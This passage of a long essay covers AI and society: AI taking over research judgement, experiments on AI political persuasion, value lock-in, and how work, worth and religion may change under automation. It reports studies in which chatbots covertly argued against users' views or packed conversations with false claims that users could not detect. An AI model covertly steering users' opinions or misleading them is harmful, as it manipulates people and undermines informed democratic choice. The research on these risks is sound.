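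The comparison is less reassuring about the number of jobs. A large container ship needs a crew of only about 20 to 25. Their jobs are skilled, but the ship has no work for most of the people who could have rowed. As with the home inspector, the total amount of work depends on how many more ships people want.

Narayanan doesn't think this outcome will happen by itself. He opposes automating the review of research papers, for instance, because reviewers help decide where a field goes next. He also thinks that letting AI own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI behaved as intended.

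In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) make a related proposal for AI research itself. Developers would train AI specifically to do research with people. They would build tests of how well a model helps people find problems, design experiments and analyse errors, then train models to do better on those tests, much as companies did with coding. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster and safer than building AI that improves itself alone, because people and AI are good at different things and people could correct the direction at each step.

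The argument about speed holds only while people still contribute something. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to surpass people on every measure in the long run, and expect successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. They also want people to remain necessary to all decision-making. But once AI is better at everything, only laws or customs would make people necessary, and the competitive pressure described earlier would work against both.

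Anthropic considers it a serious possibility that AI will automate judgement too. AI once couldn't explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles but later learned to, and it might learn "research taste" as well. The company also argues that flashes of insight are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Claude's rising scores on choosing the next research step, described earlier, give this view some support.

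Judgement also includes knowing what to leave out, and AI seems weaker at that. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists to rate the novelty, feasibility and likely truth of hypotheses related to their own papers, some taken from the papers and some generated by AI. The models rarely proposed that an expected effect might not exist. A laboratory with a long backlog needs such suggestions to decide what to leave out. But developers could train models to make them, so this weakness may not last.

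People could remain responsible for work after AI takes over the judgements it involves. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and holds them responsible for the submission. Maruccia (2026) describes a similar rule at the preprint server arXiv, where authors answer for everything in a paper however they produced it, and can lose access for a year if they leave in unchecked AI text. Such rules keep a person in the role, but they can't ensure that the person adds anything. A law might require the home inspector's signature even after AI could do all five tasks. The inspector might then spend two minutes on each house and take the blame for mistakes nobody could have found in that time.

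Employers could find out which kind of role they have created by recording what happens when people overrule AI. If the changes usually improve the result, the person is still directing the work. If the changes make no difference or make the result worse, the firm may have kept the job mainly to have someone to blame.

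## How quickly AI can change what people believe

A software engineer's role can change within a year, but their views on politics, religion and what makes a good life usually change far more slowly. Starting in the 1970s, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. If he is right, a society's values change mainly because older people die and younger people, who grew up in different conditions, take their place.

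Surveys that question the same people several times mostly suggest that people's views are settled. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 attitudes and habits that Americans reported between 2006 and 2014. A changed answer should last until the next interview if people actively update their views, and move back toward their earlier answers if their views are settled. The results were mixed but fit settled views somewhat better. Researchers found stronger evidence for settled views when they applied the same method to more than 500 questions. However, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that surveys covering short periods miss lasting changes that follow major transitions in adult life.

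Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 dies each year and a young person takes their place. Even when the young and the old differ by 40 percentage points, this turnover moves average opinion by only two-thirds of a point a year. AI can't speed it up, and would slow it down if it helped people live longer. To change beliefs quickly, AI would have to change the minds of people who are already adults.

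### A case of fast change

Adults sometimes change their minds in large numbers. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 questions from one long-running American survey and 187 from another, and found that no attitude had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage. Support rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, an average of 1.7 points a year. Smaller changes are more typical. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, compared with 43.9% in 2016.

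Younger generations replacing older ones accounts for only about a third of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013 support rose from 17% to 31% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. About a third of the people who had changed their minds said they did so because they knew someone gay. Rosenfeld emphasises Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in the 1992 presidential campaign and also personal contact, since many gay people came out to friends and family in the 1990s. Opponents lost even though they had far more money and organisation throughout and could pay for more persuasion.

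Part of the change has since reversed. In Gallup (2026) polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026. Gallup found that support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

Opinions about events can change even faster. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, or 4.3 points a year. Rosenfeld distinguishes this from an ordinary change of attitude because the war itself had changed. If AI transforms work within a few years, beliefs about work might change at a similar speed, even if no AI system tries to persuade anyone.

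### What one conversation can do

AI can change beliefs directly by arguing with people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), language models tried to persuade British participants to adopt a particular view on a political issue. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the study involved more than 42,000 people and 19 models, and views shifted by an average of around 10 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model.

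Experiments involving real elections produced similar results. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points and moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris. About one in ten of the Canadian and Polish participants changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 of the Americans.

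Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against skilled persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with either an AI system or a person, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. Human persuaders from the general public could earn a bonus of up to £10, and the other human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

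| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and researched them for eight hours | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | Another eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
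| AI limited to human speed and message length | Instructions only | About 10 |
| AI without limits | Instructions only | 13 to 14 |

No human persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. With limits, AI did only as well as the coached debaters, which suggests that it was more persuasive without them because it said more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved.

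The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, and felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So the same method could leave people better or worse informed, depending on how accurate developers make the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence.

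### How long it lasts and how many it reaches

Most of the effect wears off. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

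The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If people lost three-fifths of the remaining effect every month, only about a ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh remained. A small part of the change may therefore be fairly permanent. If each monthly conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the total after a year would be about 23 points. However, later conversations on the same subject would probably add less, and people would hear opposing arguments in between.

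Few people outside an experiment will spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Simon considers getting people's attention much harder than persuading them, and cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but limited saving. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over three million AI-written texts before the 2026 midterm elections and got about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 texts.

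*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

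Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That reasoning holds for open persuasion, but a company that secretly tilted a popular chatbot could have a larger total effect than a campaign that argued openly. Suppose the campaign's conversations were just as effective, shifting views by 0.36 standard deviations, but only one in 86 of the people it contacted had one. The average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.004 standard deviations, an eighth of what the covert chatbot achieved among its users. Even a one-point shift can decide a close election. Running the experiment for a year, on several issues at once, would show whether the covert effect keeps growing.

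### One opinion and a whole belief system

A person can change one opinion without changing the rest of their belief system. Nearly all these experiments measure one opinion, usually minutes after the conversation. To show that a belief system had changed, researchers would have to find that related opinions had also changed, that people trusted different sources or behaved differently, and that the change lasted after people spent time with family and friends.

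The few experiments that measure more than one effect suggest that opinions, feelings about opponents and actions don't change together. In an experiment with 811 people, some talked to a chatbot designed to reduce polarisation over American support for Ukraine, and the rest had a neutral conversation about the subject. The first group's views became more moderate, and some of the effect lasted a month. Their feelings about political opponents changed little, although they said they understood those opponents better. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that a conversation's effect on opinions can be a poor guide to its effect on actions. Packing in facts, for instance, works well for changing opinions but less well for prompting action.

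*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI about housing, immigration and economic policy could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen those views did not make people more confident. If this holds more widely, AI is better at weakening beliefs than at building the confident, shared convictions that hold a movement or a religion together. People who become less sure of their old beliefs might still adopt new ones, but they would probably need to do so as part of a group.

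The history of same-sex marriage also supports this. People often changed their minds because of a relationship, which gave them a reason to rethink several beliefs at once. The recent fall in support has followed party lines. AI companions might eventually have an influence similar to that of a relationship, though the persuader in the experiments was a stranger.

### When many people ask the same few systems

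People have usually gotten their answers from many sources that disagreed with one another. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to a chatbot every week, and most of these chatbots run on models from a few companies. A mistake or slant in one model can reach all its users on the same day, and an update can change its answers overnight.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested a mild form of AI persuasion. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those given this assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards, even though the assistant was offered only as help with writing.

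Style can converge even when nobody intends to influence anyone. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories better on average, but they were also more alike. Because the AI's ideas improved their own stories, writers had no reason to stop using them. The narrowing of research topics among scientists who use AI, described earlier, is a similar result on a much larger scale.

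This is good evidence that writing and ideas become more alike, but weaker evidence that convictions do, since two people can write in the same style for opposite causes. Models also differ from one another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If conservatives and liberals chose different assistants, views might converge within each camp while the camps moved further apart.

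Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models argue for. Even if every campaign could afford the best AI, the companies that build it could still favor one side. This influence would be hard to notice, because users see only their own conversations. Outsiders could check for it by regularly asking each major model the same political questions and publishing how the answers change.

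### False material and fact-checking

AI also lets people produce huge quantities of false material cheaply. The 2026 American midterms were a large natural test of its effect, and CNA reports that AI advertisements and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the elections. Researchers counted nearly 300 AI-generated political advertisements, mostly from Republicans. Campaigns spent over $187 million promoting such advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The Texas Democrat James Talarico won despite an advertisement that showed him defacing a Bible, and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan won despite one that showed him laughing at cards celebrating the 9/11 attacks.

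The Democrats might have won by more without the advertisements, so their victory doesn't prove that the material had no effect. But the result matched many of the polls, and foreign campaigns struggled to find real readers. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from their own circles. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI now persuades better than experts in studies, yet there is no sign of comparable persuasion in the real world. Some covert campaigns may not have come to light yet. Experts who spoke to CNA worried more about trust, because people who see enough convincing fakes may stop believing genuine recordings too.

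The same abilities can correct false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI can keep answering a believer's objections for as long as the person wants, while human fact-checkers rarely have time to answer them all.

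But most people don't consult fact-checkers, and those who most need correcting may trust them least. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could earn trust through a public record of accurate forecasts, or through votes from users who normally disagree, as with the notes that users of the social network X add to misleading posts. They also expect competition to favour honest models because customers will prefer them. That seems plausible for questions about tax or plumbing, where a wrong answer costs the customer money, but less so for politics, where customers lose little by accepting a flattering answer.

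### Too easily persuaded, or too stubborn to learn

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two opposite dangers. In one, anybody can hire the equivalent of an army of first-rate lawyers and lobbyists to defend any falsehood, and people without good defences believe more and more falsehoods. In the other, people realise that AI can argue convincingly for anything, so they stop listening to arguments. They would then reject true and important ideas too, at a time when AI research might be producing discoveries as unsettling as evolution once was.

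In the experiments, single conversations with AI changed people's beliefs a lot, and people could hardly tell truth from invention. The experiments are much weaker evidence that a whole population would believe whatever AI tells it. Most of the effect fades, few people seek out an argument, and rival campaigns can use the same technology. The risk would be more serious if people spent years talking to one trusted assistant whose owner wanted to influence them.

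Little evidence so far suggests that people refuse to listen to AI. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study of 1,601 Americans who read AI-written arguments on policy. Some were told that AI wrote the text, some that a human expert did, and others nothing about its source. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 points in all three groups, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

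People become more guarded when they learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation with the chatbot's actual instructions and a notice that it would try to persuade them. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated two points or more on each, while a plain AI label did little. People therefore seem to react to the intent to persuade rather than to the fact that they are talking to an AI, much as they would with a salesperson. That is healthier than general stubbornness, but it also gives dishonest campaigns a strong reason to hide their intentions.

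The experiments did not test how people would respond to a truly new idea from AI. They used familiar policies, so participants could fit the arguments into what they already knew. If AI reached a strange conclusion about ethics or physics that only other AI systems could check, people would have to trust the source instead of weighing the reasons. They might well ignore the conclusion, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, although that would sometimes be the right response.

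### Could AI freeze a set of values?

AI could also stop beliefs from changing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it might let a group keep its values in force for an extremely long time, which they call value lock-in. Soldiers and officials can change their minds and eventually die, but AI systems that did their work could stay loyal indefinitely, and a regime could copy them exactly.

Other technologies could make such a regime harder to escape. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help it find dissenters. Two countries might bind their automated armies to a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it. With enough progress in neuroscience, believers might alter their own minds so they could never lose their faith, and do the same to their children. A single world government would have no rivals to outcompete it.

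Interpretations of a text have usually changed over time, even when its words were copied exactly. When the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, it relied on a constitutional amendment from 1868. The wording was the same, but new judges read it differently. AI could remove this source of change, because a regime could use an AI to interpret the text and keep that AI unchanged.

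We can learn little about this danger from the persuasion experiments, because lock-in would depend mostly on force and control of institutions. The research on generations is more relevant. If much of the change in values comes from new people replacing old ones, then putting AI that never ages in charge of the courts, the army and the civil service would remove one of the main ways institutions change. Those institutions might then stay the same even as the public's values changed.

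But lasting loyalty also has to be maintained deliberately. Developers now replace their models every few months and often change how they behave, so a regime would need to stop its own engineers and future leaders from doing the same. It would also need to keep up with competitors whose AI was still improving. Lock-in is therefore most plausible where one government no longer faces serious competition, and much less plausible while several countries and companies can still overtake one another.

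## Work, worth and religion: the beliefs under most strain

People's beliefs about work come from years of daily practice, whereas a chatbot can shift someone's opinion of a housing policy in 15 minutes. In many societies a job gives an adult social standing, a way to fulfil their duty, a daily routine and an accepted claim to a share of what the economy produces. If AI made most human work unnecessary, governments could replace wages with cash payments, but the other things a job provides would be much harder to replace.

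The claim to a share rests on a moral rule that most children learn early: adults who can contribute should. In the New Testament, the second letter to the Thessalonians states it harshly, saying that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. Read strictly, this condemns only people who refuse to work, so it wouldn't apply in a world without jobs. But neighbours and officials often can't tell those people from people who can't find work, and unemployed people know this.

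### The work ethic

The sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) that the duty to work became unusually strict in parts of Europe after the Reformation. Medieval Christians had mostly admired the monk's life more than the baker's. Martin Luther taught that ordinary work was a calling, a task God had given each person. Calvinists also believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nobody could change the decision. Believers were anxious to know whether they were saved, and their pastors advised steady work to overcome doubt. Success at work came to look like a sign of God's favour. Calvinists also disapproved of luxury, so they saved and reinvested much of what they earned.

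Weber thought these habits outlived the faith behind them because a business now had to compete with others run the same way. He wrote, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so."

Economists have found little support for part of this account. Becker and Woessmann (2009) found in *Was Weber Wrong?* that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, but that better literacy could explain the difference. Protestants had built schools so that people could read the Bible. There is better evidence that unemployment lowers Protestants' happiness more than other people's. Van Hoorn and Maseland (2013) found this in *Does a Protestant Work Ethic Exist?*, using surveys of about 150,000 people in 82 societies. They also found that unemployment lowered happiness more in mainly Protestant societies, whatever a person's own faith.

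So part of the pain of unemployment comes from what people believe about it, and those beliefs could in principle change. But if Weber was right that habits long outlast the reasons for them, people might keep feeling ashamed of idleness for a generation or more after the economy stopped needing their work.

### Marienthal

The best-known study of a community without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village south-east of Vienna that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed in 1929 and 1930. The staff of a small research centre in Vienna had originally wanted to study how workers used their leisure. According to Freund, the Social Democrat politician Otto Bauer suggested that they study unemployment instead, and in 1931 and 1932 they surveyed all 478 families in the factory's housing.

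*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) describes a project that aimed to apply modern research methods to the psychology of unemployment, using all the material the team could collect in three months. The researchers kept a file on every family, took down life histories, and asked villagers to record their meals and how they spent each hour. They counted library loans and timed people walking down the main street. No researcher was allowed only to observe, so the team also gave out clothes, arranged free medical consultations and taught classes. Paul Lazarsfeld directed the project but did no fieldwork, and Migrant Knowledge (2020) identifies Marie Jahoda as the main author of the resulting book.

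The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. Oeser, summarising the study in 1939, reports that debating and political clubs disappeared, people came late even to meals, and 88 of 100 men carried no watch. For one whole hour of the morning, one man recorded only that it was getting to be noon. Women had lost factory wages too, but they still had households to run, and the researchers called them unpaid rather than unemployed. They walked faster than the men and stopped less often.

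The main thesis of Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933, is that long unemployment makes people apathetic, until they no longer use even the few opportunities they have. The team sorted families by what they saw on their visits:

| Attitude | What the researchers saw | Average monthly income per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | A well-kept home, plans and continued attempts to find work | 34 schillings |
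| Resigned | A well-kept home, but no plans and few hopes | 30 |
| In despair | A well-kept home, but bitterness and no more attempts to find work | 25 |
| Apathetic | A neglected home and neglected children | 19 |

Across the village, 23% of families were unbroken and 69% were resigned. The other 8% were in despair or apathetic.

The incomes in the table make the study hard to apply to a rich society run by AI. The apathetic families lived on little more than half of what the unbroken ones had, so poverty may have caused much of their apathy. The researchers also had political reasons to care about the results. Clavey (2019) places the book in debates among Austrian Marxists about the prospects of the working class, including whether unemployment would make workers revolt. The workers in Marienthal didn't revolt, which is relevant to the argument that organised resistance would stop people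 from gradually losing influence to AI, because people who lose their work may also lose the clubs and habits they need to organise.

### Losing the wage and losing the job

Jahoda later listed what a job provides besides money: structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and regular activity. To find out how much these matter apart from money, researchers have to change work without changing income, or income without changing work.

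In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had few chances to earn anything, into three groups. One group did simple survey work for a weekly payment, another received the same amount without working, and the third was a control group. Work improved mental well-being substantially more than cash alone. When the researchers offered further work without pay, 66% of the workers were willing to do it.

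This is the clearest evidence that work has a value beyond the wage, partly because most of the refugees' neighbours had no jobs either, so the workers weren't merely catching up with everyone else. But the camp offered little else to do, so the same job might add much less to the life of someone with money, friends and a choice of clubs.

German data suggest a different cause. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their days changed little because they were already out of work, yet they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to have a job. Studies of people who retire from work are less consistent. Some find better health and greater satisfaction, but Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018) found that American men's death rate rises by about 2%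 at 62, when many first claim a state pension and stop working.

Most lottery winners choose to keep their jobs. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners earned only about $1,100 less a year for every $100,000 they won. In a later study, winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade afterwards. Extra money therefore seems to do people good when they don't lose their work. But most prizes were too small to live on for life, so the winners' choice to keep working doesn't prove that they love it.

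These results suggest that the middle of the transition could be worse than the end. If AI took 40% of jobs, the people who lost them would live among people who still worked, and would probably feel much as unemployed people do now. If almost nobody had to work, being jobless would be no more shameful than being retired. The refugee experiment suggests that people would still need something to do that others valued.

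Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jewish community already gives men high standing without paid work. Only about half of its men have jobs, and many of the others study religious texts full time. Ultra-Orthodox Israelis are poorer than other Jewish Israelis, but in official surveys they are more satisfied with their lives. They have a demanding timetable, close-knit neighbourhoods and a firm belief that study serves God and their people, which is nearly everything on Jahoda's list. But their way of life also depends on wives' wages, donations and taxes from people who work, so it hasn't been tested in a world where nobody's work is needed.

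### Whether life without work would be a gain

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of work. He objects to paid work as societies organise it. Employers control much of what workers do and say, pay is unequal and often insecure, and commuting, job-hunting and recovering from tiredness take up hours outside the working day. An individual can look for a better job but can't easily escape the system. Danaher accepts that some people love their work, but replies that they could do the same things unpaid.

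Danaher is less optimistic about automation outside the workplace. Scientists find meaning partly in making important discoveries through their own effort. If AI makes the discoveries, they lose that source of meaning, and leisure doesn't restore it. Danaher considers whether people could merge with technology to stay useful, or devote themselves to games, crafts and other activities that take skill but don't have large consequences. He prefers the second option. The backlog of ideas at laboratories and the end of the game-decompilation community, whose hobbyists had never depended on the work for money, suggest that the problem he describes has already begun in a small way.

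Ben Goertzel, who runs an AI marketplace company and wants advanced AI to arrive, agrees in *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems* that not having to work for survival would be a gain, because people could give their time to art, friendship, learning and spiritual life. He warns, though, that the transition could be brutal. People were mostly glad when machines took over back-breaking labour, but AI is taking over journalism, art, programming and research, which people trained for years to do and often enjoy. He fears a lost generation of mid-career workers whose jobs vanish before they can retrain, and thinks poorer countries with weak safety nets could suffer most.

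The evidence on free time poses some problems for both authors' arguments. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) found that people who worked fewer hours during the American recession that began in 2007 spent about half of the lost work time on leisure, mostly sleep and television. Marienthal's researchers had hoped to learn what workers would do with more leisure, and saw them do very little with it, though these workers were poor and wanted their jobs back. People with secure incomes and years to adjust might do better.

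Bostrom takes the question further in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by supposing that technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people have no jobs but still have plenty to do, such as keeping fit and raising children, from deep redundancy, in which they have no practical reason to do these things either. A pill keeps them fit, and a robot looks after their children better than they can. The problem then extends well beyond work, because people now do most things for the sake of some further result.

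Bostrom thinks much of value would still remain. People could feel pleasure, have rich experiences of art or nature, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial purposes, such as getting a golf ball into a hole using only clubs. Some natural purposes would also remain because they depend on who does the thing. If a daughter wants her father to speak at her wedding, a machine can't meet that request by giving a better speech.

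The father's speech is the most convincing part of the argument, because it gives people a way of being needed that better technology can't remove. But strangers now need nurses and plumbers, and that kind of need would be lost. People with few friends or relatives might then have nobody who particularly wanted something from them. Bostrom's solved world assumes that everybody has enough and that people control how AI treats them, so we can learn little from it about the decades before then.

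### Religious responses

A third position is that work is part of human dignity and that no income makes up for its loss. The most developed version is in Catholic teaching. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished what work produces from what it does for the worker, and held that its value comes mainly from being done by a person. On this view, a machine that produced more would not replace everything that matters about work. Pope Francis added in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that giving poor people money should be temporary, and that the aim should be to let them live with dignity through work.

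Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), applies this tradition to AI. It teaches that AI systems don't have experiences, don't mature through relationships, and don't know from within what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. It thus treats work, like love and friendship, as something a person lives through and not only as a way to produce things. The encyclical also holds that justice now requires access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care, knowledge, tools and opportunities. This gives people a claim to a share of output whether or not they have a job, which is a little easier to reconcile with scarce work than Francis's view of cash payments.

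On 30 October 2026, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, quoted both passages to a meeting of AI experts and explained what they implied for the law. He said "Machines are tools, not persons", in the English wording of Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He argued that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could hide the responsibility of the people who made them and leave anyone harmed to confront "a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under informed and accountable human control.

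Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever have experiences, and the Pope's statement won't settle the question. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer. If the law made an AI agent liable for a harmful decision and the agent owned nothing, its victims would get no compensation, whether or not the agent could feel.

Other churches have distinguished work from wages more sharply. In February 2024 the Church of England's governing assembly, the General Synod, overwhelmingly affirmed the dignity of "purposeful work, whether paid or unpaid" (Church of England, 2024). The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, reminded members that in Genesis God gives people a task in the garden from the beginning. The motion also asked advisers to consider practical measures, including a basic income for citizens. By October 2025 the church's academics and policy advisers were again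 asking for a national conversation (Anglican Ink, *Renewed call for national conversation on AI and the Future of Work*, 2025). In the United States, Alabama Baptists passed a resolution on AI at their convention in November 2026 (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). Yaffee's *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (2026) describes their message as a reminder that AI is a tool and doesn't supersede faith.

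Muslim leaders discussed the same question in Cairo in January 2026, at a conference on the professions in Islam and their future in the age of AI. More than 180 people from over 50 countries attended. The conference recommended preaching that treats work as worship, and protecting workers' rights and dignity so that technology doesn't push people aside, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. Sada El-Balad's *المفتي* reports that Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, told the conference that prophets had trades and earned their living in the markets. Oman's minister of religious affairs said work is a trust and a responsibility before it is a job, according to Oman Observer's *Islamic perspective views work as responsibility*. He thought the real danger was that a profession might become a "soulless function" while people gave up their moral role in it.

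These traditions are in some ways better prepared for the end of necessary work than a secular work ethic is. People whose worth comes from being made in God's image don't lose that worth when they lose a job, and an unpaid carer is already doing purposeful work. But religious leaders have mostly addressed a world in which jobs change or become scarce. Their usual advice, to protect workers and do one's work well, doesn't yet explain how people can fulfil a duty to work when a machine does every useful task better. Caring for one another and worship seem the most likely answers, because it matters that a person does them.

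### AI in religious life

People already take religious questions to AI, though nobody has good worldwide figures. By September 2025 people had downloaded Bible Chat, a Christian app, more than 30 million times, but downloads are a poor measure of regular use. A study of ChatGPT messages that year put only about 2% of them under relationships and personal reflection, and it had no separate category for religion. Spiritual guidance is therefore probably a small share of what people ask ChatGPT, though with so many users that could still be millions of conversations.

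Americans' views on spiritual advice from AI vary with the question asked. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. But the Barna Group, which studies religion, found the same year that about three in ten thought spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did about four in ten younger adults. These findings are compatible, since someone may trust the advice and still dislike its source.

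Religious authorities have tried to use AI without handing their authority to it. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which issues official religious rulings, has forbidden Muslims to rely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran, because such tools mix sound and unsound sources and no scholar checks the result, according to iAfrica's *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta Bans Use of AI Tools Like ChatGPT*. The same article describes a robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca that answers questions in several languages and connects people to senior clerics by video for difficult ones. Dubai started a programme of AI-generated rulings in 2019 but dropped it within two years, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*.

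Clergy may be harder to replace than their sermons. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared people who heard a robot or a human preach at a Buddhist temple in Japan and a Taoist temple in Singapore. Those who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and were less committed to their religion afterwards. The researchers think a preacher has to be someone who could believe the message and make sacrifices for it. However, a robot reciting a sermon is a crude test of what a patient, well-informed chatbot might do in private over several years.

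Some of the same researchers found that religion had declined faster in countries and American cities with more exposure to robots and AI, even after accounting for wealth and other technologies. The data cover more than three million people, but places that automate early differ in many other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Organised worship of AI is very rare. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church called Way of the Future in the 2010s to promote a godhead based on AI. He closed it a few years later, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it, saying it had a couple of thousand followers. Private beliefs are harder to count. Since 2025 journalists have described users who became convinced that a chatbot was divine or had chosen them for a mission. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people,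 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure covers every kind of delusion, and many of those people would have been ill without a chatbot.

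## Should societies plan now? The arguments

Planning now means making decisions and building institutions for very advanced AI before it exists, instead of reacting as its effects appear. This is much harder because informed people disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive.

### What forecasters expect

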